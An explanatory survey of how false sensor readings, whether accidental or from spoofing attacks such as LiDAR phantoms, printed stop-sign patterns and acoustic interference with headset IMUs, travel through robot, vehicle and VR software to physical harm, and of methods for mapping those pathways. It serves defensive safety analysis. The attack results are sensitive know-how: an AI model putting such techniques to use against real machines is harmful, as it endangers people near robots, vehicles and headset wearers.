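# How corrupted sensor input leads to physical harm in robots, vehicles and mixed reality

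## How a sensor reading becomes a physical action

An embodied system is a machine that senses the world and changes it physically. Warehouse robots, self-driving cars and drones do this through motors. A mixed reality headset, which lays computer graphics over the wearer's view of the room, does it through the wearer, who walks or reaches according to what the display shows. In every case, software connects the sensing to the movement, and its only access to the world is through the sensors. If a reading is false, a self-driving car may brake when the road is clear or hit an obstacle it failed to detect.

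Researchers in robotics, vehicle safety and computer security study where false sensor readings come from, which software they pass through, and why many of them never cause harm. A pathway is the sequence of links from a corrupted input to a physical effect. Each link is an ordinary part of a working machine, so it helps to understand first how the machine normally works.

### One reading in a warehouse robot

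A wheeled robot is carrying goods down an aisle, and someone has left a pallet in its way. The robot has a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Like any sensor, the LiDAR turns a physical signal into numbers. Here the signal is the light reflected from the pallet, and the numbers are a distance and a direction. The rest of the robot's system receives only these numbers, which don't record what the light bounced off.

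Middleware carries sensor readings to the programs that need them. The most common robot middleware is the Robot Operating System (ROS), which *Enhancing robot reliability for health-care facilities by means of Human-Aware Navigation Planning* (2024) describes as a communications layer above the computer's operating system. One program publishes a reading as a message, and every program that subscribes to that kind of message receives it. Some of these programs are services, which are software functions that turn sensor data into something other parts of the system can use.

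One service works out where the robot is. Wheel sensors count rotations, an inertial measurement unit (IMU) measures acceleration and rotation, and the service can compare the LiDAR scan with a stored map. These sources err in different ways (wheels slip, IMUs drift, and one aisle looks much like the next), so sensor fusion combines the readings into a single estimate. The open-source navigation software Nav2, introduced in *The Marathon 2* (2020), includes a fusion package. The textbook method weights each reading in inverse proportion to its expected error variance, so a false reading from a sensor that the designers rated as precise shifts the estimate a lot.

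Another service detects obstacles and writes them into a cost map, a grid of the floor in which each cell holds a number for how undesirable it is to drive there. *OpenPodcar2* (2026), which describes a small research vehicle running Nav2, distinguishes a global cost map, which Nav2 builds from the stored map, from a local one, which it builds from live sensor data. The planner, the part that chooses what to do next, searches the grid for the cheapest route. Macenski, Moore and colleagues (2023), in *From the Desks of ROS Maintainers*, give the rule that one of Nav2's planners uses for the price of moving from one cell to the next:

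travel cost = d × (1 + w × c / c_max)

Here d is the distance between the cells, c is the cost in the map, c_max is the highest possible cost, and w is a weight that the operator sets. With w at 2, a metre of empty floor counts as one metre, and a metre at half the maximum cost counts as two. The pallet therefore bends the route long before the robot gets near it, and a pallet that existed only in the scan would bend it just as much. On a simulated map of 10,000 square metres, Macenski and colleagues' five planners took roughly 39 to 94 milliseconds per route.

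The controller turns the route into timed motion, using the local cost map to avoid collisions, and sends velocity commands such as "forward at 0.4 metres per second, turning slightly left". Some papers, including *From Language to Navigation Goals* (2026), call the controller the local planner. Drive electronics convert each command into current for the motors, which turn the wheels. Motors are actuators, the parts that convert a command into physical movement. As the robot moves around the pallet, the LiDAR scans the aisle from a slightly different place, and the sequence begins again. Roboticists call this cycle the sense-plan-act loop.

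Cars and drones run the same loop but emphasize different parts of it. In *SoK*, a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks and defences, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) find that self-driving cars, ground robots and drones share an architecture of perception, localization, prediction, planning and control. Cars add object tracking, which links detections of the same object from frame to frame, and prediction of where other road users will go. Drones rely heavily on the IMU because they must constantly stabilize themselves. Their low-level controllers may run 400 times a second, which leaves very little time to check a reading.

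### The same loop with a person in it

A headset also has an IMU and cameras. *On-Device CPU Scheduling for Sense-React Systems* (2022) uses ILLIXR, an open research system for headsets, as a test case. In ILLIXR, a fusion service combines the IMU and camera data to estimate the wearer's pose (the location and orientation of the head). An application draws the virtual scene for that pose, the display shows it, and the wearer responds by turning, stepping or reaching. The display and the wearer together serve the same function as the robot's motors. The wearer's movement also moves the sensors, which then produce new readings.

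Timing is a much tighter constraint here than in the warehouse. The gap between a head movement and the matching change in the picture is the motion-to-photon latency, and *Exploring Extended Reality with ILLIXR* (2020) notes that any delay the wearer can perceive causes discomfort. Headsets that show the real room through cameras have a further delay between camera and display, typically tens of milliseconds according to *Perceptual Requirements for Low-Latency Head-Mounted Displays* (2026). ILLIXR compensates for the time it spends drawing by predicting. It takes the latest pose from the IMU and extrapolates to the moment when the picture will appear, on the assumption of constant acceleration:

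predicted position = p + v·t + ½·a·t²

where p, v and a are the current position, velocity and acceleration and t is the time until display. Suppose the acceleration reading is wrong by 1 metre per second squared. Over a 20-millisecond prediction the error is a fifth of a millimetre, which nobody would notice. If the same wrong reading feeds the position estimate for a full second with nothing to correct it, the error is half a metre. The camera normally supplies the correction, which is a large part of why headsets fuse the two sensors.

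Unlike a motor, a person wearing a headset can notice that the picture is unstable and take the headset off. But the wearer cannot inspect the pose estimate, and has no reason to stop if the picture looks plausible.

### Four layers

Comparing many machines requires a more general model than the path of one reading. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in AI systems with physical bodies, provides one with four layers. The right-hand column below applies it to the warehouse robot.

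| Layer | What it contains | In the warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Physical interaction | Sensors, actuators, power, low-level communication | LiDAR, IMU, wheel sensors, motors |
| 2. System and middleware | Operating system, device drivers, message-carrying software | ROS and the drivers for each device |
| 3. Algorithm and decision | Fusion, perception, planning, control, AI models | Position estimate, cost map, planner, controller |
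| 4. Cloud-edge and data | Remote services, software updates, training data, shared maps | Updates and maps sent to the whole fleet |

The pallet reading starts in layer 1, crosses layer 2 as a message, becomes a decision in layer 3 and returns through layer 2 to the motors in layer 1. Feng and colleagues' main point is that failures seldom stay in the layer where they began. A false laser return enters at layer 1 and follows this entire route. A forged velocity command enters at layer 2 and reaches the motors without passing through perception or planning. Corrupted training data enters at layer 4 and may cause a bad movement months later in a different building.

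Feng and colleagues call the four-layer scheme an analytical reference and "not the only decomposition". *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) divides a system into perception, decision and reasoning, behaviour planning and control, and the physical environment with the people in it. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses nested capabilities that run from perception out to agents with memory and tools. A diagram that shows only perception, planning and control has no entry point for the forged velocity command, so an analyst working from it could easily miss that command. The four-layer scheme describes robots and has no layer for a headset wearer who acts on a display. Ma and colleagues' scheme does include people, as part of the physical environment.

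### Safety and security

Safety traditionally covers accidents caused by random faults, wear, bad weather or unintended interactions, while security covers deliberate acts. Sensor spoofing means making a sensor report something false by physically acting on it from outside, so it falls under security. Feng and colleagues point out that the division blurs once a machine can move, because a hostile laser pulse and an unlucky reflection can cause the same perception failure, and the software then treats both the same way.

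Accidental corruption of sensor input, such as glare on a camera, can contribute to a crash. In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver assistance system that relies on cameras alone and needs a supervising driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne obscurants. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, the software failed to detect that its cameras were impaired, or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes, and in each of those the software lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

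The error follows the same steps as in the warehouse. Light degrades the image, the perception service reports no vehicle, the planner does not slow the car, and the controller holds its speed. Two safeguards, meaning things that stop or weaken an error along the way, should have broken this chain: the software's check on its cameras, and the driver. The driver depended on the camera check for a timely warning. According to Tesla's analysis, a later update to that check might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA has not reached a final finding. It upgraded the case in March 2026 and was still requesting data in July, according to its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026).

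The distinction between accident and attack still matters when someone has to judge risk. An engineer can estimate how often low sun will blind a camera on a given road and multiply that rate by the chance that the backup also fails. An attacker chooses the moment and may choose one when both fail together, so that calculation no longer holds. The distinction matters less for safeguards. A developer's post on a robotics forum, *Detecting execution collapse before hard E-stop*, describes a program that compares a robot's commanded motion with the motion its sensors measured and can brake when they disagree. The developer built it for wheel slip and network delays, but the same check applies to a mismatch caused by an attacker.

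### Why a wrong output may change nothing

Much of the research on attacks measures component-level success, meaning that an attack makes one part, such as an object detector, produce a wrong output. Harm requires a system-level effect, in which the whole machine or its user behaves differently. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether component-level success leads to system-level effects. They took published attacks that use printed patterns to hide stop signs from detectors, filmed the altered signs on a real road, and fed the resulting detection rates into a simulated car with tracking, planning and control. The strongest attack hid the sign 71% of the time, but none of the attacks made the car run a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour.

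Tracking explains the result. A tracker keeps an object on record through a few missed frames, so the car can stop in time if it detects the sign often enough before reaching its braking distance. At 30 miles per hour that distance was about 15 metres, and just before it one of the attacked detectors still found the sign in 90.4% of frames. If misses are independent, the chance of three in a row is below one in a thousand. The simulation treated misses as independent, but real ones may not be. When Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks with the whole vehicle in mind, the violation rate rose by around 70%, so the earlier result of zero did not prove that the car was immune.

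An error can also reach the planner without changing what the vehicle does. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) tests false data in cars that share their sensor readings. In one simulated case, a false report of a car cutting in passed through both perception and prediction, but the phantom stayed far enough ahead that the planner never treated it as a close obstacle, and the car kept its speed. Other runs in the study ended in needless braking or a collision. Zhang and colleagues write, "Component-level success does not guarantee system-level harm", and map the conditions for each step as a graph.

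Component test scores are a poor guide to how the whole machine will behave, because they can understate the danger as well as overstate it. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) reports perception errors that looked harmless on the usual accuracy measures but still caused simulated cars to fail. Those measures average over many objects and frames, while a planner may depend on one object at one moment.

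### What feedback does to an error

A machine's own movement changes its next sensor reading, and sometimes this removes the error. In simulations in *MirrorGuard* (2026), a mirror reflection put a phantom car into the LiDAR data of a vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system. The vehicle stopped in every run with the attack. But as it drew closer, the visible phantom shrank, the detector's confidence fell, the tracker deleted the phantom, and the vehicle moved off. Each stop lasted less than two seconds. The attack still changed how the vehicle moved, and an unexplained stop could endanger a driver following behind.

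Feedback can also enlarge an error. *BadWAM* (2026) studies attacks on robot AI models that predict both future images and the actions to take. It evaluates the attacks over whole tasks because small shifts in action may compound each time the robot replans, causing failure only after several rounds. The researchers tested only in simulation because they could not set limits in advance on what a physical robot would do.

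A little arithmetic shows why the same loop can go either way. Let e be a robot's distance from its intended line. Suppose each pass multiplies the existing error by a and adds a fresh error b:

next e = a·e + b

With b at 1 centimetre and a at 0.5, the error settles at 2 centimetres. With a at 1.1, it exceeds half a metre within 20 passes. In real machines, a can change with speed, load or floor surface. This fits Ma and colleagues' point that the same action can be safe in one physical state and hazardous in another. They add that software modules rarely pass their uncertainty to one another, so a machine often continues when it should slow down and check again.

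A false reading is harder to handle when the controller uses it to correct itself. A controller can reduce only the error it measures. If the position estimate is 20 centimetres too far to the left, good control will put the robot 20 centimetres too far to the right, and the measured error will be zero. Detecting this requires information from outside the affected loop. Nav2's *Collision Monitor* provides some by taking sensor data directly, bypassing the cost map and the planners, and it can slow or stop the robot. Feng and colleagues go further and recommend stop functions that keep working even if the main controller is compromised. How much either safeguard helps depends on where the error began. The collision monitor can catch a planner's mistake about a real pallet, but if it reads the same LiDAR as the planner, a phantom pallet in that data will still stop the robot.

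## Methods for mapping the path from sensor to harm

A collision monitor that reads the same LiDAR as the planner gives no protection against a phantom pallet. An engineer is more likely to notice this when the monitor and planner are on the same diagram, and several research groups have published methods for drawing such diagrams since 2022. The methods differ mostly in how much the analyst records about each link. Some include only which function feeds which, while the System Error Propagation Graph (SEPG) also includes the properties an error must have to pass to the next function.

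### The action-flow model

Xu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Sensor Spoofing Attacks against Robotic Vehicles*, reviewed 71 papers on attacks against self-driving cars, drones and automated guided vehicles (driverless carriers used in factories and warehouses). To find out how many possible attacks those papers had missed, they needed a description of the vehicle that did not depend on any known attack.

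Xu and colleagues separate two kinds of estimate. The operation state concerns the vehicle itself, such as its position and speed, and the environment state concerns its surroundings, such as obstacles, lanes and pedestrians. They also divide planning into a long-term policy, such as the route to a destination, and an instant policy, such as braking for an obstacle. False sensor data corrupts one of the two estimates, and the error then reaches the controller either directly or through planning. They found seven common paths.

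| Path | Route of the error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operation state → controller | False IMU data destabilizes a drone |
| 2 | Operation state → instant policy → controller | A drone lands because its position estimate puts it in a no-fly zone |
| 3 | Operation state → long-term policy → instant policy → controller | A slowly shifting GPS position leads a car to the wrong destination |
| 4 | Environment state → instant policy → controller | A car brakes for an obstacle that is not there |
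| 5 | Environment state → long-term policy → instant policy → controller | A false voice command gives a vehicle the wrong mission |
| 6 | Path 1, then path 4 | False IMU data triggers needless motion compensation, the camera image blurs, and the car misidentifies an object |
| 7 | Path 2, then path 4 | A false position makes a car respond to the wrong traffic light |

The phantom pallet is an example of path 4. Paths 6 and 7 go through the loop twice, because the first error changes what the sensors pick up next. Only three of the reviewed papers studied such double passes, and Xu and colleagues suspect that the complexity of the interaction with the environment discouraged researchers.

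The action-flow model shows the same vehicle in more detail. It has 12 functions, including object detection, localization, path routing and motion control, with arrows for the data that passes between them. An action flow is one route from a particular sensor to the final control function, and Xu and colleagues counted 44 of them. Each flow describes only normal operation, so the analyst then asks what would happen if the sensor data at the start were false.

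Many of those flows use the same functions and differ only in their sensor, so the 44 reduce to 14 patterns. In one pattern, data from a LiDAR, a camera, a GPS receiver or an IMU passes through localization and motion planning to the motion controller. If a developer protects only the GPS receiver, corrupted data from the other three sensors can still reach the controller.

Xu and colleagues then matched the patterns with known spoofing techniques and arrived at 103 possible attacks. Earlier papers had carried out 26 of them. The other 77 are predicted attacks rather than confirmed vulnerabilities, since Xu and colleagues ran no physical tests. They judged that 41 of the 77 would need only techniques similar to published ones. The remaining 36 rested on two assumptions about how perception and localization can fail, and the evidence for each assumption was a single prototype, run on recorded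 data or in a simulator.

The model also cannot show when an error is too weak or too brief to matter. The arrow from object detection to motion planning is the same whether the detector is wrong in one frame or in a hundred, a difference that decided the outcome of Wang and colleagues' stop-sign experiments.

### A pathway that ends in a person

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *False Reality*, drew a pathway for virtual reality headsets, which replace the wearer's view of the room entirely. It has four stages:

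physical signal → sensor measurement → system service → human perception and action

In mixed reality, the last step from sensor error to harm depends on the wearer's psychology, whereas in a robot it is mechanical and an engineer can calculate it. An error below the just noticeable difference, the smallest change in a stimulus that a person can perceive, can alter what a wearer does without the wearer realizing it. A small error can therefore be more dangerous than a large one, since a wearer who sees the scene lurch will probably stop. Jiang and colleagues divide this last step into effects on perception, such as dizziness, and effects on action, such as walking into a wall. They traced three complete pathways on five commercial headsets, and their user study had 20 participants.

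The third stage is the most useful part for an analyst, because it sorts services by how they use their sensors:

- A single-sensor service depends on one source. The service that adjusts a headset's display to the distance between the wearer's eyes takes the output of a magnetic sensor directly.
- A multi-sensor correction service gets the same quantity from several sources and uses them to correct one another. For a handheld controller, an IMU and an infrared camera each give a position and orientation, and a Kalman filter (a standard method of weighing a prediction against a new measurement) reconciles them.
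- A multi-sensor fusion service combines different kinds of data. To recognize an obstacle, a learned model may take images from a camera and distances from a depth sensor.

A correction service can be checked by comparing its inputs, because two measurements of the same quantity should agree. A fusion service may have no such check, because it combines different kinds of data, such as an image and a distance, and its model has learned how much to rely on each. The type of service also affects how an analyst can work out the result of a false reading. Equations may be enough for a single sensor, but a correction service usually needs a simulation with many different inputs, and a learned fusion model usually needs numerical optimization.

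It can be hard to tell whether a service depends on one sensor or several. Jiang and colleagues' framework lists headset location as a single-sensor service that depends on the IMU, but the algorithm they describe in their experiment combines the IMU with cameras. The cameras normally correct the IMU's errors, so an analyst who accepted the single-sensor label would omit the main safeguard from the map.

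The four-stage pathway also runs in one direction only, with no arrow from the wearer's movement back to the sensors.

### The System Error Propagation Graph

SEPG is the most exact of the four methods. Zhang and colleagues define it as a directed hypergraph:

G = (V, T)

V is the set of nodes and T is the set of transitions between them. Each node has an identifier, a list of attributes and one of three types. An attack node is the point where someone interferes from outside, an error node is a wrong internal state such as a missed obstacle, and an impact node is a physical consequence such as a collision. Each transition has an identifier and a condition under which the error can move to the next node.

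An arrow in an ordinary graph joins one node to another, whereas an arrow in a hypergraph, called a hyperedge, can join several nodes to several others. This is useful when a machine has more than one sensor. Suppose a car fails to detect a pedestrian only if its camera and its LiDAR both fail to. Two ordinary arrows leading to "pedestrian not detected" could be read as meaning that either sensor error is enough. A single hyperedge starting at both errors shows that both must occur.

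The conditions refer to six attributes:

| Attribute | Values | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Low, medium, high | How closely the attacker controls the error |
| Continuity | Low, medium, high | One frame only, several frames with gaps, or reliably every frame |
| Intensity | Low, medium, high | From indistinguishable from an ordinary fault to well beyond one |
| DynamicTarget | True, false | Whether the affected vehicle is moving |
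| DynamicImpact | True, false | Whether the value of the error changes over time |
| DistanceImpactToTarget | Close, medium, far | How near the apparent event is to the vehicle |

Anything that does not fit these six goes into a comment in ordinary language, such as "LiDAR dominates sensor fusion".

In the warehouse example of the phantom pallet, the attack node is a false laser return. If the detector classifies the return as an object, it leads to the error "LiDAR detects an object that is not there". That error leads to "false obstacle in the cost map" unless another sensor overrides the LiDAR. A planning error follows if the phantom lies on or near the robot's route, and the impact node, braking, follows if the phantom is close and the robot is moving. An accidental reflection would produce the same graph from the second node onward, but SEPG has no node type for accidental causes.

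Each condition in this graph is a place where a safeguard can act, and Zhang and colleagues add defences to their graphs this way. Better sensor hardware limits the precision, continuity and intensity of the false signal at the attack node. Sensor fusion tightens the condition under which one sensor's error passes into the combined estimate. A monitor on the control software limits the planning error. The graph also shows which safeguards act on the same condition and may therefore fail together.

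### Rules for building the graph

Two analysts could easily draw different graphs of the same attack, so Zhang and colleagues wrote 27 construction rules, some of which define what counts as a node. The attack node belongs at the earliest point that the attacker controls. The analyst adds a new error node whenever the error crosses into a part of the system where it means something different, for example when a wrong detection becomes a wrong track. Impact nodes are only for physical or mission-level outcomes, so a plan to drive off the road is an error node until the vehicle moves.

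Other rules govern the attributes. An error inherits the attributes of the error before it unless a rule changes them:

- If real-world factors outside the attacker's control reduce accuracy, precision can be no higher than medium.
- If the error occurs in fewer than 90% of frames, continuity can be no higher than medium.
- Tracking can raise continuity from medium to high.
- Prediction can change the distance from medium to close, because it extends a position error into the future. A phantom car some way off can become a predicted conflict directly ahead.

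For a transition to exist, the receiving module must use the incorrect information. A tracking error requires at least medium continuity, a prediction error requires high continuity, and both require an error whose value changes over time. Collision and braking require an error close to the vehicle, which must be moving. If a later module would probably correct the error, the analyst leaves the transition out or marks it "only if recovery fails".

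These rules still leave room for mistakes. The rule that tracking raises continuity makes sense for a phantom, which stays on record through frames in which the detector does not register it. Tracking has the opposite effect on a hidden object, and it let the cars stop in Wang and colleagues' simulations. The strongest attack in that study worked in 71% of frames, so its continuity is medium at most. An analyst who applied the tracking rule mechanically would raise it to high and wrongly predict a violation. The rule about recovery gives the right answer, but the analyst has to know to use it instead of the tracking rule.

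Feedback gets too little attention. The analyst must note in a comment whether the machine's response weakens, preserves or amplifies the error, but no attribute records this and no condition depends on it. The same is true of the strength of the evidence, so apart from the comment, a link that researchers demonstrated on a complete vehicle looks the same as one they only inferred.

### Why continuity matters

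A false reading in one frame seldom does much, because trackers and filters exist to smooth out brief faults. An error usually has to last. If it succeeds in a share p of frames, and each frame is independent of the others, then

chance of n successes in a row = pⁿ

An error that appears in 90% of frames in a frame-by-frame test (p = 0.9) has a 0.9⁶, or about 53%, chance of appearing in all of six particular frames (n = 6). For that chance to reach 90%, the error would have to appear in about 98% of frames. At the stop-sign attack's 71% rate, the chance is 13%.

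The chance that an error makes the machine react is 53% if the error must persist through six particular frames, such as the last ones before a braking point. It rises to 85% if any six consecutive frames out of twelve are enough.

SEPG's levels are also coarse. An error that succeeds in 89% of frames lasts for six frames 50% of the time, and one that succeeds in 91% does so 57% of the time. The two errors are nearly the same, but under the 90% rule only the second can be rated as high continuity.

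Errors in real frames are correlated. Two images taken a tenth of a second apart show almost the same scene, from almost the same position and in similar light, so whatever fooled the detector in one will probably fool it in the next. Suppose the overall success rate is still 90%, but after a success the next frame also succeeds 98% of the time. The chance of six successes in a row is then 0.9 × 0.98⁵, or 81%. Failures also cluster. Once the error disappears, it stays away for five or six frames on average, compared with about one if frames were independent, which gives a tracker more time to drop a phantom.

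The success rate also changes as the vehicle approaches. An average of 90% could mean near-certain success at a distance and frequent failure close up, where the vehicle has to decide whether to brake. Zhang and colleagues point out that a printed pattern stays the same while the camera's view of it keeps changing. They also cite an earlier experiment on trajectory prediction, in which sustaining an error over six frames was substantially harder than causing it in one. An analyst therefore needs recorded sequences from the relevant distances. The independent-frame formula is useful mainly for showing why a per-frame score should not be read as the chance of a physical effect.

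### How well SEPG has held up

Zhang and colleagues applied SEPG to 121 papers on attacks and defences. For each attack, two experts built a graph separately, compared their versions and agreed on one. The researchers then asked 15 specialists in vehicle security to each review the graph of a paper they had written or knew well. These reviews covered about a third of the attack categories.

At least 90% of the reviewers rated the graph correct or largely correct on each of six dimensions, including the propagation paths and the conditions on transitions. All 15 considered the representation of paths sufficient, but only eight (53%) approved of how SEPG handles uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower approval to their decision to keep the method compact and qualitative, and they say it should complement realistic experiments. Eleven of the 15 thought that an expert could draw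 a graph for a familiar paper in under an hour.

This is good evidence that the graphs represent the papers faithfully, but weaker evidence about how the machines behave, because a reviewer can confirm that a graph matches a paper even if the paper overstates what the attack would do on a road. Nobody in the study tried the more demanding test of using a graph to predict an experiment's outcome before running it.

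Zhang and colleagues also tried to automate the work. They gave language models the definition of SEPG and the full text of a paper, but no example graph, and judged the drafts themselves. For the evaluation across papers, they used GPT-5 Thinking, an OpenAI model from 2025. They report that 65–70% of the drafts had no structural errors, 25–30% had one or two, and at most 5% had several. However, in their table of individual results, only 19 of the 35 drafts (54%) are marked as free of errors.

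Every model draft contained a complete chain from attack to physical impact, but some of those chains went beyond the evidence. One draft included hard braking that the attack could not cause, and several included a conflict between camera and LiDAR when the paper involved none. Because the models always completed the chain, their drafts are a poor guide to whether the evidence supports a complete chain, which is the main thing an analyst wants to find out. The models also rarely caught mistakes in the human graphs. Much stronger models have appeared since, and Zhang and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation after major updates.

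### Five descriptors for chains across layers

SEPG covers sensor attacks on single vehicles, but not false network messages or corrupted software updates, which can also lead to dangerous movements. Feng and colleagues use five descriptors for this wider range of chains of events. The entry point is where the problem starts, and the propagation path is the series of parts it passes through. The coupling interface is the boundary where it changes from one kind of problem into another, such as where a task description becomes a motor command. The physical consequence is what happens in the world. Stealth or persistence describes how hard the problem is to notice and how long it lasts.

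The coupling interface is the descriptor that the other methods lack. Feng and colleagues argue that the main risk is often a broken contract between modules that may each be working correctly by their own standards. For example, a message can have the right format but arrive too late. In a corrupted update, the interface is the point where the robot starts treating downloaded files as trusted control software, so a signature check belongs there and a better LiDAR would not help.

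Cases that otherwise look alike can differ in how long the error persists. A phantom pallet disappears when the false signal stops, but a corrupted update can affect every shift until someone replaces it. SEPG's continuity attribute measures persistence from frame to frame, not over weeks.

Feng and colleagues use the descriptors to organize six types of attack chain, ranging from sensor deception to leaked cloud data. They also trace accidental faults, such as fog or a badly calibrated sensor, along the same routes. But the descriptors are only headings, with no scales or rules for filling them in. The table that summarizes the six chains has columns for propagation, main risk and mitigation, but none for stealth or persistence. Two analysts could agree on all five descriptors and still disagree about whether the harm could happen. Feng and colleagues call a formal taxonomy of such chains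 an open problem.

### Attack trees and STPA-Sec

Safety and security engineers had ways of analysing these problems long before 2022. An attack tree puts the attacker's goal at the top, divides it into ways of achieving it, then divides those again. Some branches are alternatives, and others must all succeed together. *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020) gives the example of EVITA, a vehicle security method that uses attack trees to identify threats and assess risks to safety, privacy, finances and operation.

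Because the tree starts from the outcome, sensor errors have no priority over other causes. Under "robot moves when it should not", a false LiDAR reading and a forged velocity command appear side by side. But a basic tree has no loops and does not show how long an error must last or how close it must be. The phantom car in the *MirrorGuard* simulations, which faded as the vehicle approached, would therefore be difficult to represent.

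STPA-Sec is the security version of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that treats accidents as failures of control. The analyst lists the losses to avoid and draws the system as a set of controllers, commands and feedback. The analyst then looks for commands that would be dangerous in some situation, such as "drive forward" with a person in the aisle, and identifies what could cause them, including deliberate acts. *An STPA-based Approach for Systematic Security Analysis* (2020) contrasts this with methods that first divide a system into components and then consider how each could fail. STPA-Sec starts at a higher level and concentrates on interactions, including those with people and organizations, such as the headset wearer, the warehouse supervisor and the company that sends out updates.

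In a study of wireless software updates for cars, researchers compared STPA-Sec with CHASSIS, a method based on information flows and the possible actions of misusers. They identified more hazards with STPA-Sec, while CHASSIS was better suited to following information through its life cycle. According to *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)*, STPA-Sec supports only security goals that relate to safety and gives little guidance on identifying security concepts. An analyst can use it to find that a false position estimate might cause an unsafe command, but not to determine whether an error in 71% of frames is enough to cause one.

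The older methods therefore work well as a first step before the newer ones. An analyst can use STPA-Sec to list the dangerous commands, then draw an SEPG for each one to see which sensor errors could produce it and under what conditions.

| Method | What the analyst states about each link | Feedback | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-flow model | Which function feeds which | Up to two passes through the loop | Strength and duration of errors, defences, end-to-end models |
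| Four-stage pathway | The sensor, the type of service and the human effect | None | Mixed reality, conditions between stages |
| SEPG | Attributes of the error and a condition | Comments only | Foundation models, network attacks, accidental causes |
| Five descriptors | The boundary that the error crosses | In the text, without a notation | Scales and construction rules |
| Attack tree | Whether steps are alternatives or all necessary | None | Duration of errors, changing conditions |
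| STPA-Sec | Which command is unsafe, and in what situation | Central to the method | Security goals unrelated to safety, grading of errors |

### Foundation models and the missing probability

SEPG and the action-flow model both assume a modular machine, with separate perception, planning and control. A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes in images and an instruction and puts out robot movements. It may have no tracker whose continuity an analyst could assess and no separate planner to check for errors. The graph is then reduced to a wrong image, a wrong movement and one arrow covering everything in between. In 2022 Xu and colleagues left out end-to-end models because they considered such models not ready for commercial use. By 2026 Feng and colleagues were describing VLA models as part of robot control, so the omission now affects machines that people are building. The five descriptors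 still apply to a robot controlled by a VLA model, but they don't cover what happens inside the model.

None of the four newer methods yields a probability of harm. To calculate one, an analyst would need a number for every link:

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(first error | attempt) × … × P(harm | last error)

The vertical bar means "given", so each factor is the probability of a step given that all the earlier steps have happened. Five steps at 90% each give a combined probability of 59%, but only if each 90% already takes the earlier steps into account. Darkness that degrades the camera's image may also make it harder for the driver to catch the camera's mistake. SEPG's ratings of low, medium and high cannot be used in this formula, and an attack tree can include likelihoods only if someone supplies them.

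The chance that someone attempts an attack is the hardest factor to estimate, because it depends on a person's decision and that person may have read the same map. Analysts can instead estimate the chance of harm given an attempt, a more modest result that experiments can check. A graph can show which measurement to make first. If every route to a collision passes through one transition, such as the step from a LiDAR error to the fused estimate, a good test of that transition is more useful than another test of the detector alone.

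## Virtual reality headsets: false motion readings that misdirect a user or a robot arm

*False Reality* provides the most complete measurements of how sensor errors in virtual reality headsets lead to harm. Jiang and colleagues used sound or a magnetic field to disturb one sensor at a time from outside, then traced the resulting error to its effect on a person or a machine. In one experiment the wearer walked too far, in another a robot arm moved to the wrong place, and in the third the picture shook until people felt dizzy.

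The five devices were two Meta Quest 2 headsets with different software versions, a Meta Quest 3, a PICO 4 Pro and a Google Cardboard, which is a folding holder that turns a phone into a headset. The 20 participants were 18 to 35 years old, and 15 of them had used virtual reality before. Each took part in at least one experiment.

| | Walking | Robot arm | Display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbed sensor | IMU in the headset | IMU in the handheld controller | Magnetic sensor that measures display spacing |
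| Affected service | Position tracking | Avatar generation | Display adjustment |
| Trials in which the service failed | 68 of 80 | 70 of 80 | 98 of 100 |
| Final effect | 0.597 m past the boundary on average (15 runs) | 0.626 m displacement on average (15 trials) | Mean dizziness of 1.67 on a scale of 0 to 3 (15 people) |
| Separate test of noticing | 1 of 10 people noticed the view moving at 80% of their real speed | 2 of 10 noticed a hand offset below 0.09 m | None |

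The third row counts component-level successes. The researchers had already found the most effective settings for each device, and they used a mannequin head instead of a wearer to measure the disturbance's effects. The 68 successes in 80 trials (85%) therefore show that the service can fail, but not how often it would fail around people who are moving. The display figures also include 20 successes on the Google Cardboard, which has no motor to adjust the spacing of its displays, so those trials presumably disturbed the picture in some other way.

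### How a small tilt becomes a large position error

An IMU contains tiny parts that shift when the device accelerates or turns. Sound can make these parts vibrate, as researchers had already shown with drones, and the sensor then registers motion that never happened. In the walking experiment, these false readings changed the headset's estimate of its orientation, which in turn caused a position error.

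Gravity is a large part of the reason. The accelerometer in an IMU measures gravity along with the headset's own acceleration, so the tracking software has to subtract gravity, and to do that it needs to know which way is down. If its estimate of "down" is slightly tilted, it leaves a little gravity in the horizontal direction and treats it as movement. For a small, constant tilt that nothing corrects,

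position error ≈ ½ × g × θ × t²

where g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 metres per second squared), θ is the tilt in radians and t is the time in seconds. A tilt of one degree gives an error of about 9 centimetres after one second and 77 centimetres after three.

The tilt may also keep growing. The IMU's rotation sensor, the gyroscope, measures how fast the headset turns, and the software adds up those readings to get the orientation. If the gyroscope is wrong by a constant amount ω, the tilt grows steadily and

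position error ≈ g × ω × t³ / 6

A gyroscope error of a tenth of a degree per second produces a position error of almost 3 metres in 10 seconds, and doubling the time makes the position error eight times larger. An error in compass heading sends the estimated path off at an angle but doesn't change the estimate of which way is down. A five-degree heading error over a 3-metre walk puts the estimated position 26 centimetres to one side.

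Collabora (2022), a company that develops open-source headset tracking, reports that even expensive IMUs drift too much to work alone. Visual-inertial tracking corrects this drift by using cameras to follow corners and other distinctive points in the room. The movement of these points between frames shows how the headset has moved.

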